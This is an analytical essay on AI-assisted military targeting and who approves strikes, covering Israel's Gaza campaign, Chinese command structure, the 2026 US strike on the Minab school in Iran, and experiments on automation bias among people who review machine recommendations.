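Before 7 October, according to the officers Abraham interviewed, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* relays the Guardian's version of their testimony. After 7 October, superiors shouted at the staff for more targets. One officer said he had added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". Another said that everyone there had lost people in the attack and that he trusted a system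 that worked "coldly" more than a grieving soldier. His point deserves some weight, since grief and anger can distort judgment badly. But a person still decided how many of the machine's suggestions to accept and how many bystanders could be killed for each.

### The order of 7 October

The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the Israeli army had changed its approval levels on the day of the attack. According to Ynet, an Israeli news site that summarised the investigation, a senior command issued an order at 1 p.m. giving mid-ranking officers wide authority to strike thousands of locations. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that these officers could attack a wide range of military targets where up to 20 civilians risked being killed. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, Ynet reports, the limit had usually been zero, sometimes five,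 and rarely ten or more.

The limit of 20 was twice what the American general running the campaign against ISIS could approve in 2016 without asking a higher headquarters. Israel still reserved some decisions for senior officers. Firstpost's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that the high command approved certain strikes that endangered about 100 civilians each. It also reports that the army halved the limit for low-level targets in November 2023.

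A limit on each strike does not limit the total. An officer who approved thirty strikes in a day, each with 20 civilians at risk, could endanger 600 people without referring any decision to a superior. The order also seems to have mattered most for strikes on junior militants. A general could always review the few strikes on senior commanders, but not strikes on thousands of low-ranking men whom the army meant to attack in their family homes.

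One strike in the investigation killed a senior Islamic Jihad commander. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, he had escaped an attempt on his life in 2014 because the army gave a warning meant to protect civilians. This time it gave none, and the strike also killed 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. The summary does not identify who approved the strike, so it is not certain that a mid-ranking officer used the new authority. But the lack of a warning does show that the army had changed more than the rank required to approve a strike. A warning might have saved the family, but it might also have let the commander escape again.

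### The army's account

The Israeli army rejects much of this. IDF (2024), an official statement last updated by the Israel Defense Forces in October 2026, sets out a chain of approval. A trained analyst examines the intelligence and identifies a target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve that identification. Other specialists then add their assessments, and an operational commander decides whether to strike, after an individual estimate of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. The officers who identify a target do not decide to attack it, a separation of duties like that in the invented strike cell described earlier.

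On this account, Gospel points analysts towards objects that are more likely to be military, Lavender is a general-purpose database that connects existing information about members of armed groups, and neither may serve as the sole basis for identifying a target. In a separate reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one, and described Lavender as "simply a database".

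| Claim | Who makes it | The army's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants | Abraham's six unnamed officers; three people who spoke to the Washington Post | Denies it |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Abraham's unnamed officers | Says that Lavender is not a list of confirmed militants whom it may attack |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target | One unnamed officer, about his own work | Says that its rules require a thorough, independent examination |
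| About one marking in ten was wrong | Abraham's unnamed officers | Says that the tools reduce errors, and gives no rate |
| Mid-ranking officers could approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilians | The New York Times, citing Israeli military commanders | Says that it changed its rules of engagement and kept to the law |
| The army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days | The army itself | Its own figure |

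The two sides contradict each other about whether Lavender estimates the likelihood that somebody is a militant. Two investigations report that it does and describe the score in some detail, but the Guardian's article adds little independent support because it drew on Abraham's interviews. It is also hard to see why the army would use Gospel to estimate the military potential of a building but never build the equivalent for people, though it may have decided that people were different.

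The army and the officer could both be right about the 20 seconds, because the army describes what its procedures require and he described what he did. The army can probably punish an analyst who breaks a rule to examine each suggestion thoroughly, but such a rule is weak evidence of what happened in a room where, according to the officers, superiors were shouting for more targets.

The evidence for the order of 7 October is stronger than the evidence for the checking times because the army partly confirmed the order, although most of the newspaper's informants spoke anonymously. Ynet reports that the military denies the allegations, but according to JTA the military told the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement and had consistently used lawful methods. The army had told the Guardian that its legal policy did not change during the war. These statements are compatible because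 the one to the Guardian concerned who counts as a lawful target, and an army can keep that definition while letting a more junior officer accept more deaths around a target.

The army says that an "authorized operational commander" approves each strike, but it does not give the commander's rank or casualty limit, which would settle the question of authority. Its description would fit either a major with a limit of 20 or a general with a limit of zero.

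*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the army gives them access to its systems. It still argues that the evidence pointed to an army that had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. That seems right, but access to the software alone would not be enough, because the disputed matters include how long people looked at the screen and what their commanders told them to accept.

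### One strike at a time

The army says it assesses every strike individually, never by category. Ben Daniel, who regards the war as a genocide, thinks this made the killing possible. In his view, a process meant to impose judgment on violence instead sped it up, because officers could defend each strike individually while the total grew enormous. Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026.

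He is right that we can learn very little about the campaign from a signature on each strike. The law's test of proportionality applies to one attack at a time, and a thousand attacks that each pass could still destroy a city. It is less certain that AI was indispensable. The order of 7 October would have allowed many more deadly strikes even if people had compiled the target lists by hand, and in the exchange with Halevi, Netanyahu told him to bring down buildings whether or not he had targets.

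The army's figures indicate that the air force struck about 750 targets a day in the first 48 hours and that the army struck about 410 a day over the next 33 days. Newly produced targets could not have made much difference for most of those first 48 hours. If both figures count targets in the same way, the software does not seem to have raised the pace of strikes above its opening level. It may well have kept the pace from collapsing once the targets prepared before the war ran out. An Israeli colonel made a similar point in October 2023, telling The Jerusalem Post that the army could for the first time assemble new targets faster than it attacked them.

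Halevi's answer to Netanyahu suggests that, at least by his account, approval still constrained the bombing in those first days. It could do so because approved targets were scarce. Once the analysts could produce more targets than the aircraft could hit, a commander who wanted to hold back would have had to say so, because he could no longer cite a shortage.

### China: a commander and a commissar

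The Chinese People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party, whose leader, Xi Jinping, chairs the army's highest command, the Central Military Commission. In brigades and larger units, a commander and a political commissar share responsibility, and neither can simply overrule the other. The commissar is a career officer who looks after discipline, morale and loyalty to the Party. Both sit on the unit's Party committee, which makes major decisions collectively. The commander then carries out the military decisions and the commissar the political ones. In an emergency, the rules let the officers in charge act at once and answer to the committee afterwards.

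How much this would slow a strike depends on what counts as a major decision. Suppose a rocket brigade detects an enemy radar that will move within ten minutes. If the committee approved a plan the day before that covers such radars, the commander can probably fire without asking anyone. If the radar is beside a civilian port and the plan doesn't cover such sites, he has to find the commissar, ask a higher headquarters, or fire and explain himself later. He has good reason to ask first, because his career depends on the Party's trust.

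One common argument is that party control discourages delegation, because a system built to guarantee political obedience fits badly with the trust in subordinates that mission command requires. Purges of senior officers since 2023 have probably made initiative look even more dangerous. The Chinese military's own press has complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make a decision. These complaints show that the leadership wants better commanders, but not necessarily more independent ones.

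Party control is a reasonable ground for expecting little delegation to junior officers, but a poor one for predicting how much autonomy China will allow its weapons. A captain may be disloyal or lose his nerve, while a program applies whatever criteria the Central Military Commission has approved, in every unit. Leaders who distrust their officers might therefore be more willing to let a drone choose targets than a captain. Chinese military writers also want AI to help commanders decide faster, and a system that sends every sensor's picture to Beijing could let senior leaders approve strikes that they would once have had to leave to a brigade.

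A commissar's agreement might also work as a safeguard, like the second key in a missile launch centre, if he checks the target itself, for example whether a building is really a barracks. If he considers only whether the strike follows the Party's line, the commander is still the only person who has examined the target.

There is little public evidence on this. China has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so its present forces have no record of wartime strikes, and nothing public compares with the tapes from the Vincennes or the testimony of the Israeli officers. Regulations, official newspapers and military journals describe how command should work or what their writers hope to build. They cannot show who would approve an attack when the commissar is out of reach and the target is about to move. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep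 control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not specify which humans or cover conventional strikes.

### The same software under different limits

Comparing the three countries directly proves little because they differ in almost everything besides their software. The posts that approve strikes are also poorly documented in Ukraine and barely visible in China. Comparing Israel's own practice over time is more useful. The army had used Gospel since 2021, and its limit on civilians at risk had usually been zero, if the reporting is right. On the afternoon of 7 October the limit for mid-ranking officers rose to 20, and in November it fell by half for low-level targets. None of these changes needed a new version of the program. A commander can change the level of approval in an afternoon, which sends the same list of suggested buildings to a different officer.

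Sharing the same data does not determine the level of approval either. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the Israeli army's Matzpen software unit, describes headquarters, soldiers, pilots and ships all having the same system and data during the war of 2026. Because a general and a lieutenant both see the same data, the general could let her decide or take the decision away from her. Delta allows the same choice in Ukraine, and a Chinese system of this kind could put a brigade's targets before the Party committee.

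The volume of targets still puts pressure on whoever makes that choice. At the average rate of the first 35 days in Gaza, a single general deciding every strike would have had about 200 seconds for each, working day and night. He would have had to let targets wait, appoint more generals or delegate the authority. Israel's reported order delegated it on the first day, before anyone knew how many targets there would be.

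## The 2026 Iran war and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation of one of those strikes. By comparison, the Israeli army struck about 750 targets a day at the start of its campaign in Gaza, by its own figures. US Central Command ran the American attack on Iran with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System.

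General Michael Kurilla, a former head of Central Command, said in April that the command had built a system able to attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. Lyngaas quotes him in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* as adding that his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using the same system against Iran.

### One target every 86 seconds

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets in a day comes to one every 86 seconds. It is tempting to read this as the time somebody had to consider each strike, but that would be true only if a single officer had approved every target, one after another, on the day of the attack. The average depends on how many officers worked in parallel and for how long:

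time per target = number of approving posts × hours each post worked ÷ number of targets

Staff had also prepared many of the targets before the war. The table shows the average for 1,000 targets, using invented numbers of posts and an invented ten-day preparation period.

| Approving posts | If they approved everything during the 24 hours | If they spread it over ten days of 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
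| 1 | 86 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |

The only public number in this calculation is the count of targets, which is a minimum. Neither the Los Angeles Times nor CNN reports how many officers could approve strikes, how many targets they had approved in advance, or how long they spent on each. The 86-second figure therefore describes the pace of the bombing and gives little idea of how carefully anyone decided on the strikes.

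In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, which included assessing how each one served the aims of the operation. People involved in the Pentagon's review told the Los Angeles Times that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes before the attack on Iran. Staff surely spent some of those hours copying data between systems, but a person who copies an entry by hand has to read it and may notice something odd about it.

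### The school and the dead

That day, American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran, with two Tomahawk cruise missiles while attacking a naval base fewer than 100 yards away. The base belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force that reports to the country's supreme leader. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which shows the school building inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

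Most published death tolls seem to come from Iranian officials, and the United States has not confirmed any of them. The most detailed is from the prosecutor in Minab, who gave a final toll of 156 in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the 156 as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

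Iranian state media also gave a higher toll of at least 168 children and 14 teachers. They may have mistaken the total number of dead for the number of children. Press TV, an Iranian state channel, later reported 168 dead, 123 of them children, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The prosecutor's figure seems the safest because it accounts for each group of victims, though it still depends on the Iranian authorities.

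In March the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand questioned the early figures in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), asking why there would be dead boys at a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls, so the press's usual description of it as a girls' school is probably incomplete. Zand also said that the school served the children of Guard naval personnel and that Iran was using civilians as shields. Amnesty International urged Iran to move civilians away from military sites where feasible. Iran may well have been wrong to allow a school so close to a base, but that would not make the school a lawful target or excuse an attacker from checking what the building was.

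Accounts also differ on the timing of the blasts. A photograph caption published by Fox News mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, a Reuters report by Stewart and Ali, cites the munitions specialist N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who thought that several weapons had hit the school and the base at almost the same time. The published evidence is too thin to show which account is correct, but if the strikes were 40 minutes apart, somebody might have seen the result of the first and stopped the second.

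### An old record and a warning

The Pentagon's records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, which it had once been. Nobody corrected the entry, and staff fed it into Maven with other potential targets. The site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. By then there was plenty of evidence that the building was no longer a Guard facility, some of it in the military's own systems.

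| Evidence | Date | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Wall and separate entrance, visible from space | By 2016 or 2017 | The main database kept the old classification |
| Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings in a commercial satellite image | 2018 | No published sign that targeting staff used it |
| An analyst's note that the site had changed | 2019 | Stayed in a tool with no connection to the main database |
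| Satellite images of dozens of people apparently playing in the yard | December 2025 | No published sign that targeting staff used them |
| Automatic warning that the intelligence was years old | Before the strike | Reached senior officers, according to CNN's sources |

The last row comes from a July 2026 CNN report based on three anonymous sources familiar with the decisions. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises the report and identifies the two databases that supplied the old intelligence. One is the Modernized Integrated Database, which the Pentagon has long used for targeting. The other is MARS, an AI-powered platform meant to replace it.

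The Romanian summary by Antena 3 CNN gives the most detail on procedure. A senior officer had to approve any site with such a warning before staff could add it to the strike list. Two of the sources said that senior commanders went ahead to save time, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. None of the published summaries names these commanders, gives their ranks, or establishes whether the same person later ordered the attack.

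Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that President Trump's administration lowered the authorisation level for lethal force and widened the categories of targets, according to more than a dozen current and former national security personnel. The rank required may therefore have fallen since the previous administration, but this describes general policy and does not establish who approved Minab. If CNN's sources are right, a senior officer had to look at this entry, so the approver's rank was probably not the main failing.

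Analysts had too many records to update before the bombing began, so they gave priority to targets they expected the military to strike first. These were mostly mobile targets and those that threatened American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. This order made sense for the American side, but it left fixed sites until later, and many records on the strike list were more than ten years old.

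The weakness in this order of work was that an old record will still guide a missile to a fixed building, even though the people using it may have changed completely. According to its record, the Minab site also belonged to the Guard's navy, which Central Command wanted to hit on the first day because it could threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The site was therefore a high priority for striking even though it was a low priority for checking.

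Nobody later in the chain was well placed to catch the mistake. A targeting officer could choose the right weapon for a naval facility, and a lawyer could confirm that an enemy's naval facility is a lawful target, without either noticing the mistake. Unlike the pilot in the warehouse strike, the crew of a ship that launches a Tomahawk cannot see the target.

### What software contributed

Pentagon investigators listed over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated images among the causes of the strike. According to the Los Angeles Times, some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, for reasons that remain unclear. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the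 government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

If this account is right, the staff were relying on Maven for a check it was not doing, and would have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that someone or something had examined the record. Training could have corrected that belief, but the Army had not yet made Maven part of its training. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

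The two main accounts are hard to reconcile. CNN's sources describe a system that warned its users, while the newspaper's describe people who wrongly expected Maven to warn them. Neither account confirms it, but the warnings may have appeared in the target-development tool without carrying over to Maven. In that case, the senior officers who approved the list would have seen them, while staff who handled the target afterwards would not.

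Much less evidence supports the idea that an AI model chose the school. Lyngaas reports that Anthropic's Claude and other tools sifted data and flagged potential targets during the war, but wrote in May that it was not yet clear whether AI had played any role in this error. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* covers a letter from three Democratic senators asking for inspectors general to investigate reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated data at Minab. The letter cites press reports and adds no new evidence.

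The wrong classification was in a human-made record that had been wrong for years before Maven handled it. A staff working on paper could have bombed the school from the same record. Software probably raised the risk by helping Central Command prepare so many targets for one day. If the command could have prepared only 200, it might have left an unverified fixed site for later, though it might also have kept this one because of its interest in the Guard's navy.

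### "Humans make decisions"

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." He added that AI was not making lethal decisions. A Pentagon official told CNN that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool.

On 16 September, witnesses before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, disputed the value of such assurances. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. One argued that an approval button does not demonstrate control.

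Hegseth's statement is probably true of Minab. People classified the site, put it on the list and launched the missiles, and people apparently accepted the warning about old data. The principle is also useful because it stops a commander from blaming a program. But it concerns who decided, and the failure at Minab was in what those people knew when they decided. The department would also have to identify them before the principle could have much effect.

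The witnesses' argument fits the case better, though not perfectly. The entry described the site as a Guard facility, and the analyst's 2019 note was in another tool, so even an officer who studied the entry carefully would not have found a school. To that extent, the officer approved a mistake that nobody at that post could have detected from the file.

CNN's report complicates this defence. An officer who reads that the intelligence is years old can send the record back without knowing about the school. He can't verify the target himself, but he can see that nobody else has done so recently. The system also did roughly what reformers want from automatic escalation, because it referred a doubtful record to a more senior person. That person had authority and a reason to hesitate, but apparently put speed first.

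Sending records back takes analysts' time, and how much depends on how hard each check is. In an invented example, 1,000 records carry a warning and an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare each with a recent image. The work takes 250 hours, which 32 analysts could do in one eight-hour shift. If each record takes four hours, because a barracks can look much like an office from above, the same analysts need almost 16 shifts. The Minab school seems to have been closer to the 15-minute case, given its football pitch and play markings.

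Commanders wanted to strike quickly so that the first attack would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That is a strong reason to hit a missile launcher at once, but a much weaker one to hit a fixed site with a warning attached. Planners could have left such a site off the first day's target list until somebody had checked it. The US government chose the date of this attack, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide.

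Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. In September, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, as Article 57 requires, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

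"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Still, the reported decision to override the warning matters legally, because it is harder to call a mistake honest if the person who made it had been told the information was unreliable. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report.

### The offices meant to prevent civilian harm

The Pentagon had once employed experts to check who was inside a building. They worked in a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, which the Biden administration set up after the mistaken Kabul drone strike of 2021. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) describes them watching who goes in and out, estimating how many civilians are nearby, and considering whether a smaller bomb would do.

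Hegseth asked the military's top commanders in early 2025 how far he should cut the programme. According to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, nine chose the mildest option, a cut of 65 per cent, and two rejected all the options and asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". Hegseth cut much more than any commander had wanted. Fadel and Bowman report that the staff fell from more than 150 to about two dozen, while the Los Angeles Times reports that fewer than 20 remained. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though SAN reports that the command later refilled a handful of posts.

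A May 2026 review by the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had begun to shut down the programme although the law required them to maintain it, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Meetings had stopped, staff had left or moved to other work, and some funding had ended, without a formal decision on the programme's future. In May 2025 the department had asked Congress to repeal the law that requires its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained forces and developed methods for reducing harm. Congress had not repealed it.

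Al Jazeera, citing The Intercept, adds that the department had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives, and that 133 actions were unfinished at the end of 2025, when the plan was due to be fully in place. The department had also stopped paying for an online platform to record and track civilian harm. The cuts therefore affected how it examined past strikes as well as how it planned new ones. If nobody records that an old database entry led to a bad strike, the staff planning the next campaign have less reason to distrust old entries.

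The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leaders at a hearing that they were already breaking the law. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll acknowledged the legal duty and attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation. Reorganisation could explain missed meetings, but it does not easily explain a request to repeal the law. Wes Bryant, who had led civilian harm assessments at the centre before he lost the post, called the inspector general's review a whitewash because it ignored what he considered a deliberate attempt to close the programme at once.

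The review covers the state of these offices and does not establish that the cuts caused the deaths at Minab. Officials in the separate strike investigation told the Los Angeles Times that no civilian harm specialist had reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. The officials blamed the staff cuts and a decision to leave the specialists out of planning, so a larger team might have made no difference if nobody had consulted it.

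It is uncertain whether the specialists would have caught the error. They might have started from the same database entry, and ten people could not have studied a thousand sites closely in a few days. But their job was to look for civilians, and one look at the December 2025 images would have given them good reason to ask questions. By late August the Pentagon was considering increasing the number of specialists to about 70, but Hegseth had not yet approved the increase.

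### The investigation as of December 2026

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Within a week, Reuters reported that military investigators thought American responsibility likely. In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it". Appointing an outsider gives the inquiry some distance from the people who approved the strike, but Cooper, who ordered the inquiry, heads the command that carried out the strike.

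Reports on the investigation's progress conflict. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had for months failed to launch the final phase of a full investigation, according to Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026). In September, officials said the investigation begun in March had been nearly complete for several months. The two accounts may concern different reviews. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* distinguishes a delayed intelligence review from the independent investigation, whose staff had already interviewed service members involved in the strike.

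In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carries this account and the department's reply that the investigation was still under way. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of its completion, but the bill might achieve little while officials say the work is unfinished.

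By early December the Pentagon had apparently still not published the report. In late November the newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* (Banner and Backbone, 2026) cited legal scholars at Just Security who wrote that the United States had neither acknowledged the strike nor credibly shown that somebody else was responsible. President Trump said in June that "mistakes are made", and in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Iran says it has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries.

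Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027 and gain subpoena power. The committees could then demand the strike list, the text of the warning and the name of the officer who accepted it.

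## Experiments on people who approve machine recommendations

In March 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote him as adding that AI could do in seconds what used to take hours or days. Both statements would still be true if an officer approved every target the system recommended. Psychologists can test whether people are still exercising judgment by giving them some wrong recommendations and counting how many of those they accept.

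### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and loss of skill

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's recommendation without enough checking, can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a clinic that the software marked as a depot. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence may have made an error of omission over the Minab school if the lack of an alert reassured them.

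Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject sound advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes as an example and says that its Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner. This overstates what Aegis could do, but the crew did disregard the correct altitude in the system's computers.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. An analyst who has accepted a program's labels for a year may get worse at reading images unaided, and so at noticing a wrong label. Psychologists found a related problem when they compared three automated aids for a supervisory control task. People who had used the most automated aid had difficulty going back to working by hand.

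### Gauges and Tomahawk missiles

Much of the early military work concerned the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. Mary Cummings, an engineering researcher, tested a rough prototype of a decision aid for retargeting the missile. More automation did not necessarily improve the operators' performance, and the test showed a potential for automation bias.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested whether people rely more on automation when they are short of time. Participants had to match Tomahawk missiles to missions. Under time pressure they used the automation significantly more often, but their way of solving the problem did not change significantly. More frequent use gives a faulty aid more chances to mislead people, though it is not automation bias in itself.

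*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an early laboratory experiment, unrelated to weapons, in which Linda Skitka and colleagues had people monitor simple gauges while doing a tracking task. An automated aid sometimes gave wrong instructions, although participants could have checked evidence that contradicted them. Of 40 participants, 39 made errors of commission by following wrong instructions. Cummings takes this to mean that participants almost always followed such instructions, but the count shows only that nearly all of them did so at least once.

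### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task and a far larger sample of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided from a picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds. In most of these they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

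People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, rose to 25 per cent for those with some background, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they have. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Skill in the practice rounds made more difference, with people who got every round right switching 18 per cent of the time on AI advice and those who got every round wrong switching more than 25 per cent of the time.

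The study is good evidence of who follows a machine's advice but weaker evidence of who follows it too readily, because switching answers is an imperfect measure of bias. A decision aid is meant to help people correct wrong answers. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to want help. They also had no way of knowing that the adviser was right only about half the time, however the researchers described it.

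The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. Participants switched their answers on AI advice more often in the harder rounds, by 3.5 percentage points, but those rounds seem to have combined a shorter time limit, seven seconds instead of ten, with pictures that hid more of the aircraft.

### Cadets and Israeli personnel

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. For the easier rounds, which could be answered by looking carefully at the picture, they estimated with a statistical model that cadets would switch to wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and members of the public 18.2 per cent. The simpler rates in the paper, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower, apparently because they also count rounds in which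 the AI was right.

The paper tentatively suggests that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference. But the cadets were not assigned to West Point at random, and they differed from the public sample in other ways. They were more accurate in practice (77 per cent against 52), took the test three years later, and attended a single American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Within the model, neither practice accuracy nor knowledge of AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something about the cadets seems to have protected them, but it can't be identified from this study.

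Cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if such descriptions are accurate. But in this experiment the tested adviser was right no more often than the untested one, so the description changed cadets' answers without giving them better information about the aircraft.

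The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of rounds for both groups, which is probably misleading. The AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or roughly 258. If the cadets had rejected correct advice in 229 of those, they would have turned it down almost nine times in ten. More likely, in most of the 229 rounds they had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

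*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, has the largest of these military samples. They built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

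This is the best evidence here against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But the paper compares trust in software with trust in human analysts, and a person can trust software less than an analyst and still trust it too much. The result is therefore compatible with the testimony of the Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target. That officer also worked under demands for more targets, which an experiment can hardly reproduce. A reader who summarised the paper in a comment on Schneier's post wrote that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, approvals can rise for reasons unrelated to the software.

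Another study, published by the Australian Army Research Centre, put people in realistic simulations and recorded their choices rather than relying on surveys alone. The findings suggest that people working with a decision aid may sometimes ignore its output. This would concern a commander who buys such a system to improve decisions as much as blind trust would.

### How many wrong targets pass

Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer approves all 900 correct ones and catches some share of the errors. The last column adds a second reviewer who catches the same share of the errors the first one missed.

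| Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved | Wrong share of all approved targets | Wrong targets left after a second, independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 20 | 2.2 per cent | 4 |
| 50 per cent | 50 | 5.3 per cent | 25 |
| 10 per cent | 90 | 9.1 per cent | 81 |

In the bottom row, the reviewer made almost no difference. One target in ten was wrong before the review and one in eleven was wrong after it, although a person approved every strike.

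The aircraft experiments allow a rough estimate of how often people would catch wrong advice. To do so, a participant had to answer correctly at first and then refuse to switch. If people were as accurate in the easier rounds as they had been in practice, cadets would have managed this about 69 per cent of the time and the public about 34 per cent. A strike cell would probably do worse, because the practice rounds had no time limit and the picture contained everything needed for the right answer. The advice in the experiments was also wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People may therefore be less likely to notice the errors of a program that is right nine times out of ten.

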